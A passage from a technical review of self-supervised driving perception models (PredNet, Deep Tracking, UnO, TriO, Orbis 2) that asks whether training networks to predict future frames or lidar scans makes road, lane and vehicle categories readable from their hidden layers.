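A_(l+1) = MaxPool(ReLU(conv(E_l)))

where conv is a set of learned filters and MaxPool keeps the largest value in each small block. The representation R_l is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory from one frame to the next. It combines its own previous state, the previous error and the representation from the layer above.

If a pixel has brightness 0.7 and the network predicted 0.5, the error units hold (0.2, 0). If the pixel's brightness is 0.4 instead, they hold (0, 0.1). The two values sum to the absolute error, which training minimises. Each layer passes only its errors to the layer above, so if the lowest layer predicted a frame perfectly, the next layer would receive only zeros.

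The researchers compared two loss settings. L0 counts only the pixel errors in the lowest layer, while Lall also counts the errors in the higher layers, at a tenth of the weight.

PredNet's developers trained a four-layer version on about 41,000 frames from KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving around a German city, and tested it on dashboard video from Los Angeles. When trained to reduce prediction error only in its lowest layer (L0), the network had a mean squared error per pixel of 0.00313, compared with 0.00795 for repeating the last frame. When trained to reduce error in all layers (Lall), its pixel error was 6% higher than with L0. In one sequence, the network predicted the movement of an oncoming car and filled in the ground it left behind. When the researchers shuffled the order of the frames, the predictions became blurry and mostly resembled the previous frame, so the network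 relies on motion.

A network could fill in the ground behind a moving car without knowing about objects, by shifting each patch by its last displacement and filling the gap with nearby texture. Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, found similar behaviour when they trained PredNet on short videos of people handling objects. It copied the last frame if nothing had moved, continued smooth motion, and blurred the moving region otherwise. When it had to continue from its own predictions, it went back to copying after two steps. They concluded that the design leads the network to learn short-term interpolation. This makes PredNet less likely to learn about lanes, because knowing where lanes are should help prediction mainly over several seconds.

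### Reading the steering angle from PredNet

To find out what PredNet's representation contains in a driving scene, Lotter and colleagues trained the network from scratch to predict the next frame in about seven hours of mostly highway video. Comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, had released the video. They then fed the network ten frames at a time and fitted a linear readout to estimate the steering angle from the representation units of all layers.

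With 1,000 labelled examples, the readout explained 74% of the variance in the steering angle. With 25,000, its mean squared error was 2.14 square degrees, or a typical error of about 1.5 degrees. Comma.ai's own network, trained directly on steering with 396,000 labelled examples, had a mean squared error of about 4 square degrees.

PredNet's apparent ability to learn from very few labels in this comparison may come partly from seeing motion, because it received ten frames and Comma.ai's network received one. The test frames also came in continuous chunks from the same 11 videos as the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the readout would work on a new drive.

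Training on prediction made the steering angle easier to read. The Lall version strongly outperformed an untrained PredNet with random initial weights, and the L0 version did better still. In an earlier experiment with computer-generated rotating faces, however, Lall made the identity of a face easier to read than L0 did. Neither loss is better in general, and a small change in how errors are weighted during training can change which properties are easy to read.

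Predicting the steering angle is a poor test of segmentation, because a network can largely infer the angle from the motion of the whole image. Suppose a car drives at 30 metres per second through a curve with a radius of 600 metres. It turns at 30/600 = 0.05 radians per second, or about 2.9 degrees per second. If the camera's field of view is 60 degrees and the image is 160 pixels wide, distant scenery moves sideways by about 7.6 pixels per second. At a steady highway speed, a network could estimate the steering angle from this average shift alone, without distinguishing lanes from vehicles.

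Results with rotating faces suggest that PredNet learns motion best. A linear readout could not recover the speed of sideways rotation from the untrained network at all, but it explained over 85% of the variance in that speed from each of the last two layers of the trained network.

The steering readout already worked reasonably well after a single frame and improved with more, so part of the information must come from the appearance of the scene, such as the direction in which the road bends, and not only from motion. But a rough representation of where the asphalt lies would be enough for that, without separate lanes or cars.

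PilotNet always sees a single image, so it can't use motion. In this respect, its ability to steer on real roads is better evidence that it represents road layout than PredNet's readout is, even though both estimate steering. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, 2018) found that a network can predict recorded steering very accurately and still drive catastrophically badly, so a low steering error doesn't prove good driving.

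Tests of PredNet outside driving give little reason to expect it to learn clear categories. Rane and colleagues attached a classifier to its top layer and trained the two together to recognise 174 actions. The classifier reached 28.2% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for the best published system. *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020) compared PredNet with other predictive models and found that PredNet predicted best overall but separated categories least well.

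Neither the NVIDIA group nor the Harvard group tried to read road, lanes or vehicles directly from the hidden layers. This was normal at the time. *Visuomotor Understanding for Representation Learning of Driving Scenes* (2019) notes that few earlier studies had used semantic segmentation to test learned representations. It tested networks by retraining them on Cityscapes and CamVid, two datasets of labelled street images. Retraining changes the weights, so the scores measure how useful each network was as a starting point for segmentation, but not how well it separated the classes before retraining.

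## Deep Tracking: predicting laser scans at one road junction

In *End-to-End Tracking and Semantic Segmentation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ondrúška, Dequaire and colleagues (2016), from a robotics group at the University of Oxford, trained a network to predict laser scans and then tried to read classes of road agents directly from its hidden layers. The PilotNet and PredNet groups had not taken this second step. The Oxford group's scanner stood still in the middle of a busy junction, so anything that moved in the recording was moving by itself. The fixed scanner rules out the shortcut that may have made steering easy to read from PredNet, where the car's own turning shifts the whole image.

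### From laser scans to a grid

The scanner measures distances in a single horizontal plane. The group recorded 75 minutes at 8 scans per second and used 65 minutes for training, without labels, and the other 10 for testing. They converted each scan into a 100 × 100 grid of 20 cm cells, covering 20 × 20 metres around the scanner.

Every cell holds two values, each 0 or 1. One records whether the scanner could observe the cell, and the other whether the cell contained something solid. To fill in the grid, the group traced each laser beam outwards. The cells it passes through are visible and free, the cell where it stops is visible and occupied, and the cells beyond that are not visible. A bus therefore blocks the scanner's view of a wedge of cells on its far side. The traffic was so dense that the scanner never had a view of the whole junction.

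At this resolution, a pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres per second moves one cell per scan, and a car at 8 metres per second moves five.

The network has three layers, each with 16 numbers (channels) for every cell. These numbers form its hidden state, which it carries from one scan to the next. In simplified notation, each layer computes

h_t = g_t h_(t−1) + (1 − g_t) c_t

where h_t is the hidden state after scan t, c_t is a proposed new value and g_t is a gate between 0 and 1. The network calculates c_t and g_t from the previous hidden state and the layer's input, using small learned filters. If the proposed value is zero and the gate stays at 0.99, a number keeps 90% of its size over ten scans. With the gate at 0.5, it keeps only 0.1%. The network can therefore learn what to keep and what to overwrite. A final filter turns the hidden state into a probability that each cell is occupied.

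### Why the network fills in hidden objects

The method comes from *Deep Tracking* (2016), an earlier paper that used simulated scans. Ondrúška and Posner wanted a network that outputs the whole scene, including the parts that the scanner cannot observe. But a recording doesn't contain those parts, so it can't be used to check the network's output for them. Counting errors only on the visible cells of the current scan doesn't solve this, because the network can copy its input and never learn to place anything in a hidden cell.

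They solved the problem by making the network predict later scans. At the junction, the network received ten scans and then ten blank grids in which no cell was visible. It had to output the occupancy at each of the ten blank steps, up to 1.25 seconds ahead, and the real scans from those moments served as targets. The loss for each step is

L = −Σ v_i [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

where p_i is the predicted probability that cell i is occupied, y_i is 1 if the later scan found it occupied and 0 if it was free, and v_i is 1 only if the later scan observed the cell. If the network predicts 0.8, the cell adds 0.22 to the loss if it turns out to be occupied and 1.61 if it turns out to be free. If a bus blocked the view, the cell adds nothing.

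To predict a pedestrian's position during the blank steps, the network has to store the pedestrian's last position and speed, then shift the predicted position by one cell per step. After training, a van that hides a pedestrian creates nearly the same situation, because the cells behind it contain the same zeros as a blank grid, so the network keeps shifting the predicted position behind the van. Training did not teach it to leave such cells empty, because its input did not show which cells would be visible in the later scans.

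The network also completes shapes. A laser beam hits only the near side of an object, so no scan observes the cells inside it, and the network's output there does not affect the loss. In the simulation, where the objects were discs, the network still drew whole discs. Ondrúška and Posner suggest that the whole scene is easier to represent than the part a scanner observes. The network thus learned a modest form of segmentation without labels, joining an object's visible edge to its unseen interior.

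In simulation, Ondrúška and Posner also trained the network on the true scenes, including the hidden parts, and the results were almost identical to those from training only on what the sensor could see. At the real junction, nobody knew what was behind the buses, so this comparison was impossible, and the evidence that the network tracks hidden people consists of example sequences.

### Comparison with a hand-built tracker

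Ondrúška and colleagues compared the network's forecasts with those of a conventional tracker from their lab. It groups laser points into objects, matches the objects from scan to scan and estimates their velocities with a Kalman filter, which combines a predicted position with each new measurement. Wang, Posner and Newman describe an earlier version of the tracker in *A New Approach to Model-Free Tracking with 2D Lidar*.

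Both systems predicted the next ten scans. The score for occupied cells was F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which uses the same counts as IoU but gives TP double weight. The network beat both the tracker and the original, simpler Deep Tracking network, although its accuracy fell as it predicted further ahead. Dequaire, Ondrúška and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep tracking in the wild*, a longer account of this work, that most of the improvement over the original design came from the gated memory. Tripling the number of channels without adding gates made little difference.

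The comparison shows that a network can learn useful motion patterns without a hand-written model of objects, but it is weaker evidence that the network separates one object from another. The tracker keeps a list of individual objects, whereas the network outputs only occupancy, so two pedestrians walking side by side may form a single blob. The score also includes walls as well as moving traffic, and walls are easy to predict because they stay still.

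### A separate memory for each cell

An ordinary convolutional network applies the same filters and constants everywhere, so it cannot distinguish two places that look alike. Ondrúška and colleagues gave each cell its own learned constants in the formulas for g_t and c_t. These constants, which they call static memory, stay fixed after training.

Static memory makes up most of the network's 1,010,193 weights. The three layers of 3 × 3 filters with 16 channels need only about 35,000, and the output filters add few more. Dequaire and colleagues attribute only 489,648 of a later version's 1,506,865 weights to static memory, but they appear to count just one of the three constants that each channel has in each cell. Counting all three gives 1,468,944, or 97%.

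To find out what the static memory contains, the group ran the network without any input, so any pattern in its output could only come from that memory. The network still gave high probabilities of occupation where buildings stood, and higher probabilities for pavements than for the middle of the road. The published picture shows the logarithm of the probabilities, which makes small differences between rarely occupied cells easier to see.

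This counts as knowledge of road layout only in a narrow sense, because the network has memorised where the road is at this junction but has not learned to recognise roads. Someone could produce a similar map without a neural network by counting how often each cell was occupied during the 65 minutes. Pavements stand out because people spend more time there, so an empty pavement might look like road, and a road with a permanent queue might look like pavement. In this respect the map resembles the Cityscapes baseline that ignores the image. Dequaire notes in her doctoral thesis, *Predictive Sensing for Field Robotics* (2019), that the learned constants cannot be used at a different location.

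### Reading classes from the hidden state

For the classification test, Ondrúška and colleagues hand-labelled 800 training scans (equivalent to 100 seconds of recording) and 200 test scans. They labelled only cells that contained something solid, using four classes: pedestrian, cyclist, car or bus, and static obstacle. Empty road has no class, so the test cannot show whether the network represents road or lanes.

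They then trained a small readout to predict the class of each cell from the hidden state, again giving the network blank grids so that the readout would also work for occluded objects. Dequaire and colleagues, who repeated the test with 1,000 training and 400 test scans, state that classification errors changed only the readout's weights. The network therefore learned its hidden state only from prediction. According to Dequaire's thesis, the readout was a single layer that covered 7 × 7 cells at a time. It was therefore a linear probe, but it could pick up part of an object's shape by itself because it combined information from an area 1.4 metres wide.

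In the 2016 study, classifying from the hidden state gave a negative log likelihood of 49.1, where lower is better. A three-layer convolutional classifier using a single raw scan scored 102.0, despite careful tuning. Halving the value means taking the square root of the typical probability assigned to the correct label. If the raw-scan classifier typically gave the correct label a probability of 50%, the hidden-state classifier would give it about 72%.

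The readout's main weakness was telling cyclists from pedestrians, which often have similar shapes in a horizontal laser scan. The thesis reports that in the later version, the readout recognised 89.5% of cyclist cells and labelled another 9.1% as pedestrian. But 31.8% of the cells it labelled as cyclist belonged to pedestrians. Part of the problem may be that training gave rare classes more weight in the loss. Pedestrian cells outnumbered cyclist cells by roughly 20 to 1, so this weighting strongly favoured labelling doubtful cells as cyclist.

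Dequaire also points out that some cyclists rode slowly or stopped, while some pedestrians ran. We would expect a network to confuse the two if prediction leads it to sort road agents by how they move. Individual channels also suggest this kind of sorting. In a three-second sequence, Dequaire and colleagues found a channel in the second layer that followed pedestrians walking in one direction, and one in the third layer that responded only to a car. But they selected these channels themselves, and the first doesn't show that the network has a channel for pedestrians in general.

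### Separating memory from learned features

The comparison between 49.1 and 102.0 doesn't show how much of the gain comes from features that distinguish the classes. The raw-scan classifier received one scan, while the hidden state summarises many. A single scan contains no information about speed, so even a perfect classifier would have had trouble telling a pedestrian from a cyclist of the same shape. The hidden state also benefits from static memory, which can help the readout identify a wall by its location.

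Dequaire and colleagues provide better comparisons, measured by IoU:

| Network | Static obstacles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on prediction, with static memory | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Trained on prediction, without static memory | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Trained on prediction, with static memory, last layer only | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
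| Not trained on prediction, with static memory | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The combined score appears to pool all cells, so the rare cyclists hardly affect it. The best network's mIoU is 0.85.

Static memory accounts for only a small part of the result. Removing it lowered the combined score from 0.93 to 0.89 and mostly affected static obstacles. The forecasts barely changed, probably because ten scans are enough to show where the walls are.

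Training on prediction mattered much more. A network with the same design, including a memory for past scans, scored only 0.62 without it. That network was slightly better on static obstacles and much worse on everything that moves. This is good evidence that learning to predict made the classes of road agents easier to read. The papers do not make clear whether the hidden layers of the network without prediction training kept their random weights or learned from the labelled scans. If they stayed random, the result is a comparison with an untrained network, but if they learned from the labels, it shows that 1,000 labelled scans were not enough to teach the network the same distinctions.

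This comparison still doesn't fully separate the effect of memory from that of features, because a network that was never trained to predict may not have learned to store past scans well. The group did not report results for a classifier trained directly on ten raw scans at once, which would help separate the two. If that classifier also reached about 0.9, the main benefit of prediction would be that it preserves recent movement in a convenient form.

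The drop from 0.93 to 0.81 when the readout used only the last layer suggests that some of the class information lies in earlier layers. The comparison is not exact, however, because each network was also trained to forecast from the same layers that the readout used. The two networks forecast about equally well, so forecasting accuracy isn't a good measure of how easily the classes can be read.

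None of these tests shows that the network uses object classes to predict. It must use the positions and movements in its hidden state, because during the blank steps it has no other information about moving objects. But a pedestrian's recent speed may be enough to predict where they will be over the next second, even if the network does not identify them as a pedestrian. The group did not alter the hidden state to test whether class information affects the predictions.

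### Deep Tracking from a moving car

When the scanner is on a moving car, even a parked van moves through the grid. *Deep Tracking on the Move* (Dequaire, Rao and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by shifting the network's hidden state to match the car's motion, which is estimated from camera images. If the car moves forward one metre, the network shifts the hidden state back five cells before it processes the next scan. The loss also excludes areas that only come into range as the car advances, because the network could not have predicted them.

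The 2017 paper tested this on 27 km of city driving, with different streets for training and testing. The network received five scans and predicted the next five, half a second in total. Correcting for the car's motion improved the forecasts at every step, but the uncorrected network did surprisingly well. The paper's main explanations are that the car mostly drove straight at a steady speed, so the network could learn a typical shift, and that walls and buildings made up much of the score.

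Dequaire's thesis supports both explanations. The two networks performed about equally well at speeds below 2 metres per second, which made up 40% of the test frames, and the gap widened as the car went faster. In one sequence at 45 km/h, the uncorrected network completely lost track of a passing car but still predicted the buildings correctly. Its F1 score was only about 0.1 lower than the corrected network's, so a good overall score doesn't show that a network can track moving vehicles.

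Dequaire trained a readout to tell moving discs from stationary ones in simulation, instead of repeating the four-class test with a moving scanner on real streets. Both kinds of disc had the same size and shape, so the readout could succeed only if the hidden state contained information about movement. Its accuracy rose over the first five scans, as the network received more evidence, and barely fell once the input went blank. Without earlier training on prediction, the network failed at this task completely. This confirms that training on prediction makes movement easy to read from the hidden state, but doesn't show that it creates categories such as "cyclist".

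The moving network also had little opportunity to learn about roads. It no longer used static memory, and its input included only laser points between 0.6 and 1.5 metres above the ground, which leaves out kerbs and lane markings. In one test sequence, it lost track of a car that turned sharply right. Dequaire attributes this to the network's lack of information about the road ahead, and in the next chapter of her thesis she adds the road layout as an input.

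## Predicting lidar occupancy from a moving car: UnO and TriO

Deep Tracking worked with a single horizontal slice of the street and predicted about one second ahead. UnO, a network built eight years later at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, takes full three-dimensional lidar sweeps from a moving car and predicts occupancy up to three seconds ahead. The same group followed it in 2026 with TriO, which adds cameras and radar. A car can change lanes or finish a turn in three seconds, so learning where the road goes can improve these networks' predictions more than Deep Tracking's.

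### Free labels from a laser ray

Deep Tracking's grid already relied on a laser ray crossing empty space until it hits something solid. *UnO* (Agro, Sykora and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to continuous positions instead of grid cells. It labels every position on the ray between the sensor and the return (the point that reflected the laser) as empty, labels the first 0.1 metres behind the return as occupied, and leaves everything further back unlabelled.

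The training targets come from later sweeps, as they did in Deep Tracking. UnO receives five sweeps, 0.6 seconds apart, and outputs the probability that a given point (x, y, z, t) is occupied. The loss is

L = −(1/|Q|) [Σ_(q in Q⁻) ln(1 − f(q)) + Σ_(q in Q⁺) ln f(q)]

where f(q) is the predicted probability at point q, Q⁻ is a sample of empty points, Q⁺ is a sample of occupied points and |Q| is the number of points in both. Each point incurs the same penalty as a visible cell in Deep Tracking.

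On a 20-metre ray, the empty stretch is 200 times as long as the occupied one. Points sampled evenly along the ray would mostly be easy ones in empty air, so Agro and colleagues draw 900,000 empty points and 900,000 occupied points for each training example.

Asphalt is solid, so a lidar ray that hits the road marks that point as occupied too. The labels therefore don't distinguish between road, cars and walls. If UnO separates them internally, it learned to do so without labels for those categories.

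### From sweeps to a single point

UnO's encoder sorts the laser points into a grid seen from above, with cells about 16 cm wide. It turns each point's position and time into 128 numbers and adds these up across the points in each cell. Further layers condense the grid into a bird's-eye-view feature map, which covers 250 × 200 metres and holds 128 numbers for each square about 62 cm wide. This map is the relevant intermediate layer because all information about the scene must pass through it.

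The decoder takes the map and a query point. It reads the map at the query's x and y position, uses that reading to compute an offset, and reads the map again at the shifted position. For a query two seconds ahead, the second position could be where an approaching car is now. The decoder then combines both readings with the query's coordinates and outputs a probability. It has only 0.06 million of UnO's 17.4 million weights, so the encoder must hold most of what the network learns.

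The network isn't given the lidar's future position, so it can't predict only the surfaces that the lidar will hit. As the car drives past a parked van, later rays may hit the van's side or rear, and the predicted occupancy has to fit all of them.

### What UnO learned without labels

UnO predicts occupancy for a whole vehicle even when the lidar sees only part of it. Deep Tracking also completed shapes, but its scanner never moved, so it got little evidence about the far side of stationary objects. A moving car regularly gets that evidence. 4D-Occ, an earlier model that learns occupancy by predicting how far each lidar ray travels, mostly predicted occupancy only at visible surfaces.

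UnO can also predict several possible futures for one road user. In the published examples, it predicts that a vehicle may change lanes or stay in its lane, and that a pedestrian may stay on the pavement or step onto the crossing. When a car's acceleration is uncertain, the predicted occupancy stretches along the car's path.

UnO gives each point its own probability of being occupied, so it can't represent that a car in one place rules out the same car being in another. One car that may end up in either of two lanes can produce the same output as two cars that may or may not be there. In *HilDA*, Wozniak, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) criticise point-by-point occupancy losses for this, because they don't explicitly reward a coherent scene. So the output isn't a list of separate vehicles, even where the predicted occupied regions have the right shape.

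Agro and colleagues also measured recall by object class on Argoverse 2, a collection of driving recordings from six US cities. People had drawn boxes around the objects, and recall was the share of the space inside the boxes that a model predicted as occupied. To compare models fairly, they set each model's threshold to give a precision of 70%. UnO had an overall recall of 67% and beat 4D-Occ in almost every class, with especially large gains for strollers, cyclists and motorcycles.

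UnO also had better overall recall than a network of the same design trained only on the labelled boxes. Agro and colleagues suggest that the label-trained network also had to learn which solid things count as objects, which is hard for rare or small classes.

UnO's high recall on cyclists shows that it predicts occupied space where a cyclist will be. It could do this without distinguishing cyclists from other objects of similar size and speed, so testing whether it represents classes requires some labels.

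### Reading vehicles with few labels

To test this, Agro and colleagues fine-tuned UnO to predict which parts of the scene, viewed from above, vehicles would occupy. They replaced the height in each query with a learned constant and continued training on labelled boxes. They scored the fine-tuned model by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve.

UnO beat two supervised systems, MP3 and ImplicitO, with every amount of labelled data tested, from one frame to the full Argoverse 2 training set. With a single labelled frame, it could separate vehicles from everything else to some degree. With roughly a tenth of the labels, it outperformed both competitors trained on all of them. In a later comparison by the TriO group, which used three-dimensional boxes, fine-tuned UnO scored 59.0% and ImplicitO 45.3%.

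This kind of fine-tuning changes all the weights, so it is weaker evidence about the representation than a frozen probe. Agro and colleagues also ran a version with the encoder frozen, in which 100 labelled frames could change only the small decoder. They compared four ways of pretraining the same design:

| Pretraining task | Error in forecast laser points (m², lower is better) | Average precision for vehicles, encoder frozen |
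|---|---|---|
| Predict the length of each ray | 1.79 | 20.7% |
| Predict the free space along each ray | 1.16 | 39.6% |
| Predict occupancy, points sampled evenly along the ray | 0.84 | 43.6% |
| Predict occupancy, equal numbers of empty and occupied points | 0.83 | 52.3% |

This is much better evidence because the design and the labels were the same in all four cases, so the gap between 20.7% and 52.3% must come from what the network learned in pretraining. The test still isn't a linear probe, because the decoder is nonlinear and starts from its pretrained weights. A frozen encoder with random weights would also have been a useful control.

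The last two versions forecast laser points almost equally well, but their vehicle scores differ by 8.7 points. Agro and colleagues explain that static background dominates the forecasting score, while evenly spaced samples provide too little training on moving objects. As with Deep Tracking, forecasting accuracy is a poor guide to how easily classes can be read from the network.

Freezing the encoder reduced accuracy only slightly with up to 100 labelled frames. With more, full fine-tuning was more accurate, perhaps because the decoder was too small to use the extra labels. The results with few labels are therefore better evidence of what UnO learned from prediction than the results with many.

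The comparison doesn't show whether predicting the future matters, because all four tasks use future sweeps and the table has no version trained only on the present.

### TriO: adding cameras and radar

Sykora, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *TriO*, use lidar, cameras and radar both as inputs and as sources of training targets. For any point in space and time, TriO outputs the probability of occupancy, the probability that the point belongs to an obstacle instead of the ground, and a velocity. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

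L = λ₁ L_occ + λ₂ L_flow + λ₃ L_seg

TriO takes its occupancy labels from lidar rays, as UnO does. Its velocity labels come from radar, which measures how fast something approaches or recedes. Training compares this measurement with the predicted velocity along the radar's line of sight. A car crossing at a right angle to that line gives a reading of zero however fast it drives, so the network has to combine readings from different directions. It still makes errors on sideways motion.

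TriO's only categories are "obstacle" and "ground". It doesn't separate cars from pedestrians or one car from the next. Two procedures produce the labels:

- Metric3Dv2, an existing image network, estimates the distance and orientation of the surface at each pixel. Smooth surfaces that face upwards count as ground.
- A second procedure fits small planes to the ground in the lidar data and measures how far each point lies above them. The obstacle probability rises steeply at a height of around 20 cm.

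The lidar label takes precedence unless it is uncertain and the image label is more reliable. Sykora and colleagues call TriO unsupervised because nobody annotates data for it, though they acknowledge that some of Metric3Dv2's training data involved human work. But the lidar and image labels are still segmentation supervision, since other algorithms mark the segments and TriO learns to reproduce them. TriO's ability to separate obstacles from road is therefore not evidence that networks learn this distinction through prediction.

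On recordings of unexpected objects in the road, such as chairs and bags, TriO reached an average precision of 81.6%, despite training on a different dataset. UnO reached only 23.1% when trained with the same obstacle labels. DIO, another lidar-only model from the same group, reached 74.8%, so most of the gap between UnO and TriO comes from the network's design rather than TriO's additional sensors.

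In forecasting laser points, TriO has a lower average depth error than UnO on the public Argoverse 2 leaderboard (1.82 metres against 2.24) but a higher Chamfer distance, which averages squared distances between predicted and real points (10.90 m² against 8.10). When Sykora and colleagues retrained UnO, its Chamfer distance was 11.41 m², slightly worse than TriO's.

After fine-tuning on labelled vehicles, TriO had higher average precision than UnO. It scored 63.3% against UnO's 59.0% on Argoverse 2, which has no radar, and 60.5% against 51.6% on the company's own long-range recordings, which include radar. In those recordings, the gap widened beyond 200 metres, where TriO scored 42.6% and UnO 27.2%.

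Nearly all of TriO's lead over UnO on the long-range recordings must come from the sensors and the design rather than better pretraining, because a TriO with no pretraining still reached 59.7% there, and 41.0% beyond 200 metres. Pretraining did improve the velocity estimates considerably, and it seems to matter more when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled examples, TriO performed about as well as the strongest competing models did with 10,000. That result is hard to attribute to prediction, because Sykora and colleagues partly credit the obstacle labels.

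### When the classes are already in the input

Liu, Zhao and Rhinehart (2025), in *Towards foundational LiDAR world models with efficient latent flow matching*, report similar savings in labels. Their model first compresses each occupancy grid into a much smaller code, then generates the codes of future frames by flow matching. During training, it mixes the true future code z with random noise ε. Leaving out a scaling factor, the mixture is

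x_t = (1 − t) ε + t z

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true code). The network sees the mixture and the past frames, and learns to output z − ε, the direction from noise to code. To make a forecast, it starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in ten small steps.

Liu and colleagues pretrained this model on unlabelled occupancy from half of the training recordings in nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. They then fine-tuned it on labelled frames from the other half. The scores are mIoU for forecasts one second ahead:

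| Share of the labelled half used | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 24.7% |
| 25% | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| 50% | 28.1% | 30.8% |
| 100% | 30.5% | 31.6% |

Pretraining nearly doubles the score when labels are scarce and adds about one point when they are plentiful. But the past frames in this test already have their classes marked, so the model only has to predict where the cells marked "car" will go, without recognising a car itself. The result is good evidence that knowledge of movement transfers from unlabelled recordings, but very little evidence about whether a model learns the classes by learning to predict.

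### How far geometry leads to categories

Several groups doubt that occupancy teaches a network much about categories. Sirko-Galouchenko, Boulch and colleagues (2024), in *OccFeat*, point out that the geometry it teaches is the same for every class. They pretrained a camera network to predict which blocks of space around the car are occupied, and added the task of predicting DINOv2 features for the occupied blocks. Both tasks concern the present moment, not the future. They then fine-tuned the network with 1% of the nuScenes labels and measured IoU in a view from above:

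| Pretraining tasks | Vehicles | Map classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 20.1% |
| Occupancy | 22.8% | 25.2% |
| DINOv2 features | 17.4% | 23.4% |
| Both | 24.3% | 25.4% |

Adding features to occupancy helped, as Sirko-Galouchenko and colleagues expected, but occupancy alone accounts for 9.1 of the 10.6 points gained on vehicles and 5.1 of the 5.3 gained on the map. Features contributed more on a second network design, but occupancy still brought most of the improvement, so the case against geometry looks rather weak.

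The part of OccFeat's network that processes camera images had already been trained on labelled photographs. That training may have supplied the categories, while the occupancy task taught the network where to place them in space. Because of this pretraining, which UnO lacks, OccFeat's results don't show how much a network can learn from lidar geometry alone.

OccFeat shows that a network can gain a lot from learning the three-dimensional shape of the present scene, without predicting how it will change. Some of what UnO learned about vehicles may likewise come from completing shapes rather than anticipating movement, a possibility its frozen test left open.

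In *GASP*, Ljungbergh, Lilja and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison. They rebuilt UnO and trained it to also predict future DINOv2 features and the path the car went on to drive. The extended network beat UnO on every driving task they tried, by an especially large margin on semantic tasks such as map segmentation. They conclude that future occupancy provides strong cues about geometry and time but lacks rich semantic information. The DINOv2 features may not account for all of the improvement in map segmentation, because the car's path also shows where the road runs.

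Wozniak and colleagues likewise combine a future-occupancy task with DINOv2 features, and they describe lidar as geometrically precise but semantically sparse. That description fits UnO's results reasonably well. An occupancy task has a good chance of setting vehicles apart because their shapes and movements are distinctive, but it may not separate a pavement from a car park, since both can be flat and empty.

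### Lanes without height

Lane paint is at most a few millimetres thick, so a lidar ray that hits a painted line ends in practically the same place as one that hits bare asphalt and produces the same occupancy labels. Predicting lane lines correctly slightly lowers the loss on camera frames, but it has almost no direct effect on the occupancy loss.

UnO can't detect lane paint in its input either, because each laser point comes with only its position and time, without the strength of the reflection, which often differs between paint and asphalt. UnO could learn about lanes only from things like kerbs and barriers and from the way traffic moves.

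TriO receives reflection strength and camera images, so its input includes the lane paint. But its obstacle labels mark all lanes and the lines between them as ground. HilDA's occupancy target excludes the ground.

The indirect reward can be large. If a car enters a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 15 metres per second, a forecast that continues straight ahead will be about 10 metres off after three seconds. A network that has learned to follow the road avoids this error. It doesn't necessarily need lanes for that, since kerbs and parked cars may also show where the road bends. Lanes matter more when two cars approach a junction side by side and only one is in the turning lane.

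Agro and colleagues show an example in which the fine-tuned UnO correctly predicts the end of a left turn, and they take this as a sign that it implicitly understands the map. This is weak evidence, because the movement of a car that is already turning reveals much of its path. A better test would freeze UnO's feature map, train a probe on it to find lane centres, and compare that probe with one trained on the raw laser points. The closest test to this is GASP's map segmentation, which Ljungbergh and colleagues ran with both frozen and retrained encoders. It is one of the tasks on which UnO fell furthest behind.

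## Driving video models: how well road and cars can be read from Orbis 2 and its rivals

Lidar occupancy leaves out lane paint, brake lights and anything else that has colour but no depth. Camera video includes them, and several groups have built large networks that generate the next seconds of a drive as video. A team at the University of Freiburg used a linear probe to compare six such models, and its own model, Orbis 2, scored highest by a clear margin. Road and cars are easy to read from Orbis 2's intermediate layers, but it is much less clear that the model learned them by predicting video. The team trained the model's tokenizer to imitate DINOv2, and the classes are almost as easy to read from the tokenizer alone.

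### How a video model predicts the next frame

A frame of 512 × 288 pixels in three colours holds 442,368 numbers. Most video world models first compress each frame with a tokenizer, whose encoder turns each patch of the image into a short code and whose decoder turns codes back into an image. Orbis 2 uses 16 numbers for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, so the whole frame becomes 9,216 numbers. A second network, the predictor, receives only the codes of past frames and generates the codes of the next frame.

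Mousakhan, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Orbis*, describe how the first version of the model learned to do this. They used flow matching, as in the lidar model of Liu and colleagues, except that the predictor learns the direction from code to noise instead of from noise to code. The loss is

L = ‖v(x_τ, past frames) − (ε − x)‖²

where v is the predictor's output, x is the true code of the next frame, ε is random noise, and x_τ is a mixture of the two in which noise has the share τ.

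Suppose one number in the code is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.5 and the correct output is −1.2. Subtracting 0.25 × (−1.2) from 0.5 gives back 0.8. To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 30 small steps. It then adds the new frame to the past frames, drops the oldest and starts on the next frame. Errors can build up in the resulting sequence, called a rollout, because later frames depend on earlier generated ones.

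The loss weights every number in the code equally, so the tokenizer largely determines which errors increase it most. If the code describes colours and textures, the predictor reduces the loss most by getting those right, but if the code resembles DINOv2 features, confusing a car with a bus in a patch can increase the loss a lot.

Engineers can add the noise in two ways. In teacher forcing, the past frames stay clean and only the next frame is noisy, much as in a rollout. In diffusion forcing, every frame gets its own random noise level. One clip might contain a clean frame, a half-noisy one and one that is almost pure noise, and the predictor has to restore them all.

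### The two levels of Orbis 2

Mittal and colleagues published Orbis 2 in July 2026 and revised the paper in November. They trained the model on 5,890 hours of driving video, 21 times as much as they used for the first Orbis. Orbis 2 has 1.07 billion weights, split between two levels that predict at different speeds.

The upper level works with an abstract code at two frames per second. Its tokenizer learned to match DINOv2 features in compressed form. The upper predictor uses five past frames to generate the next one, half a second ahead.

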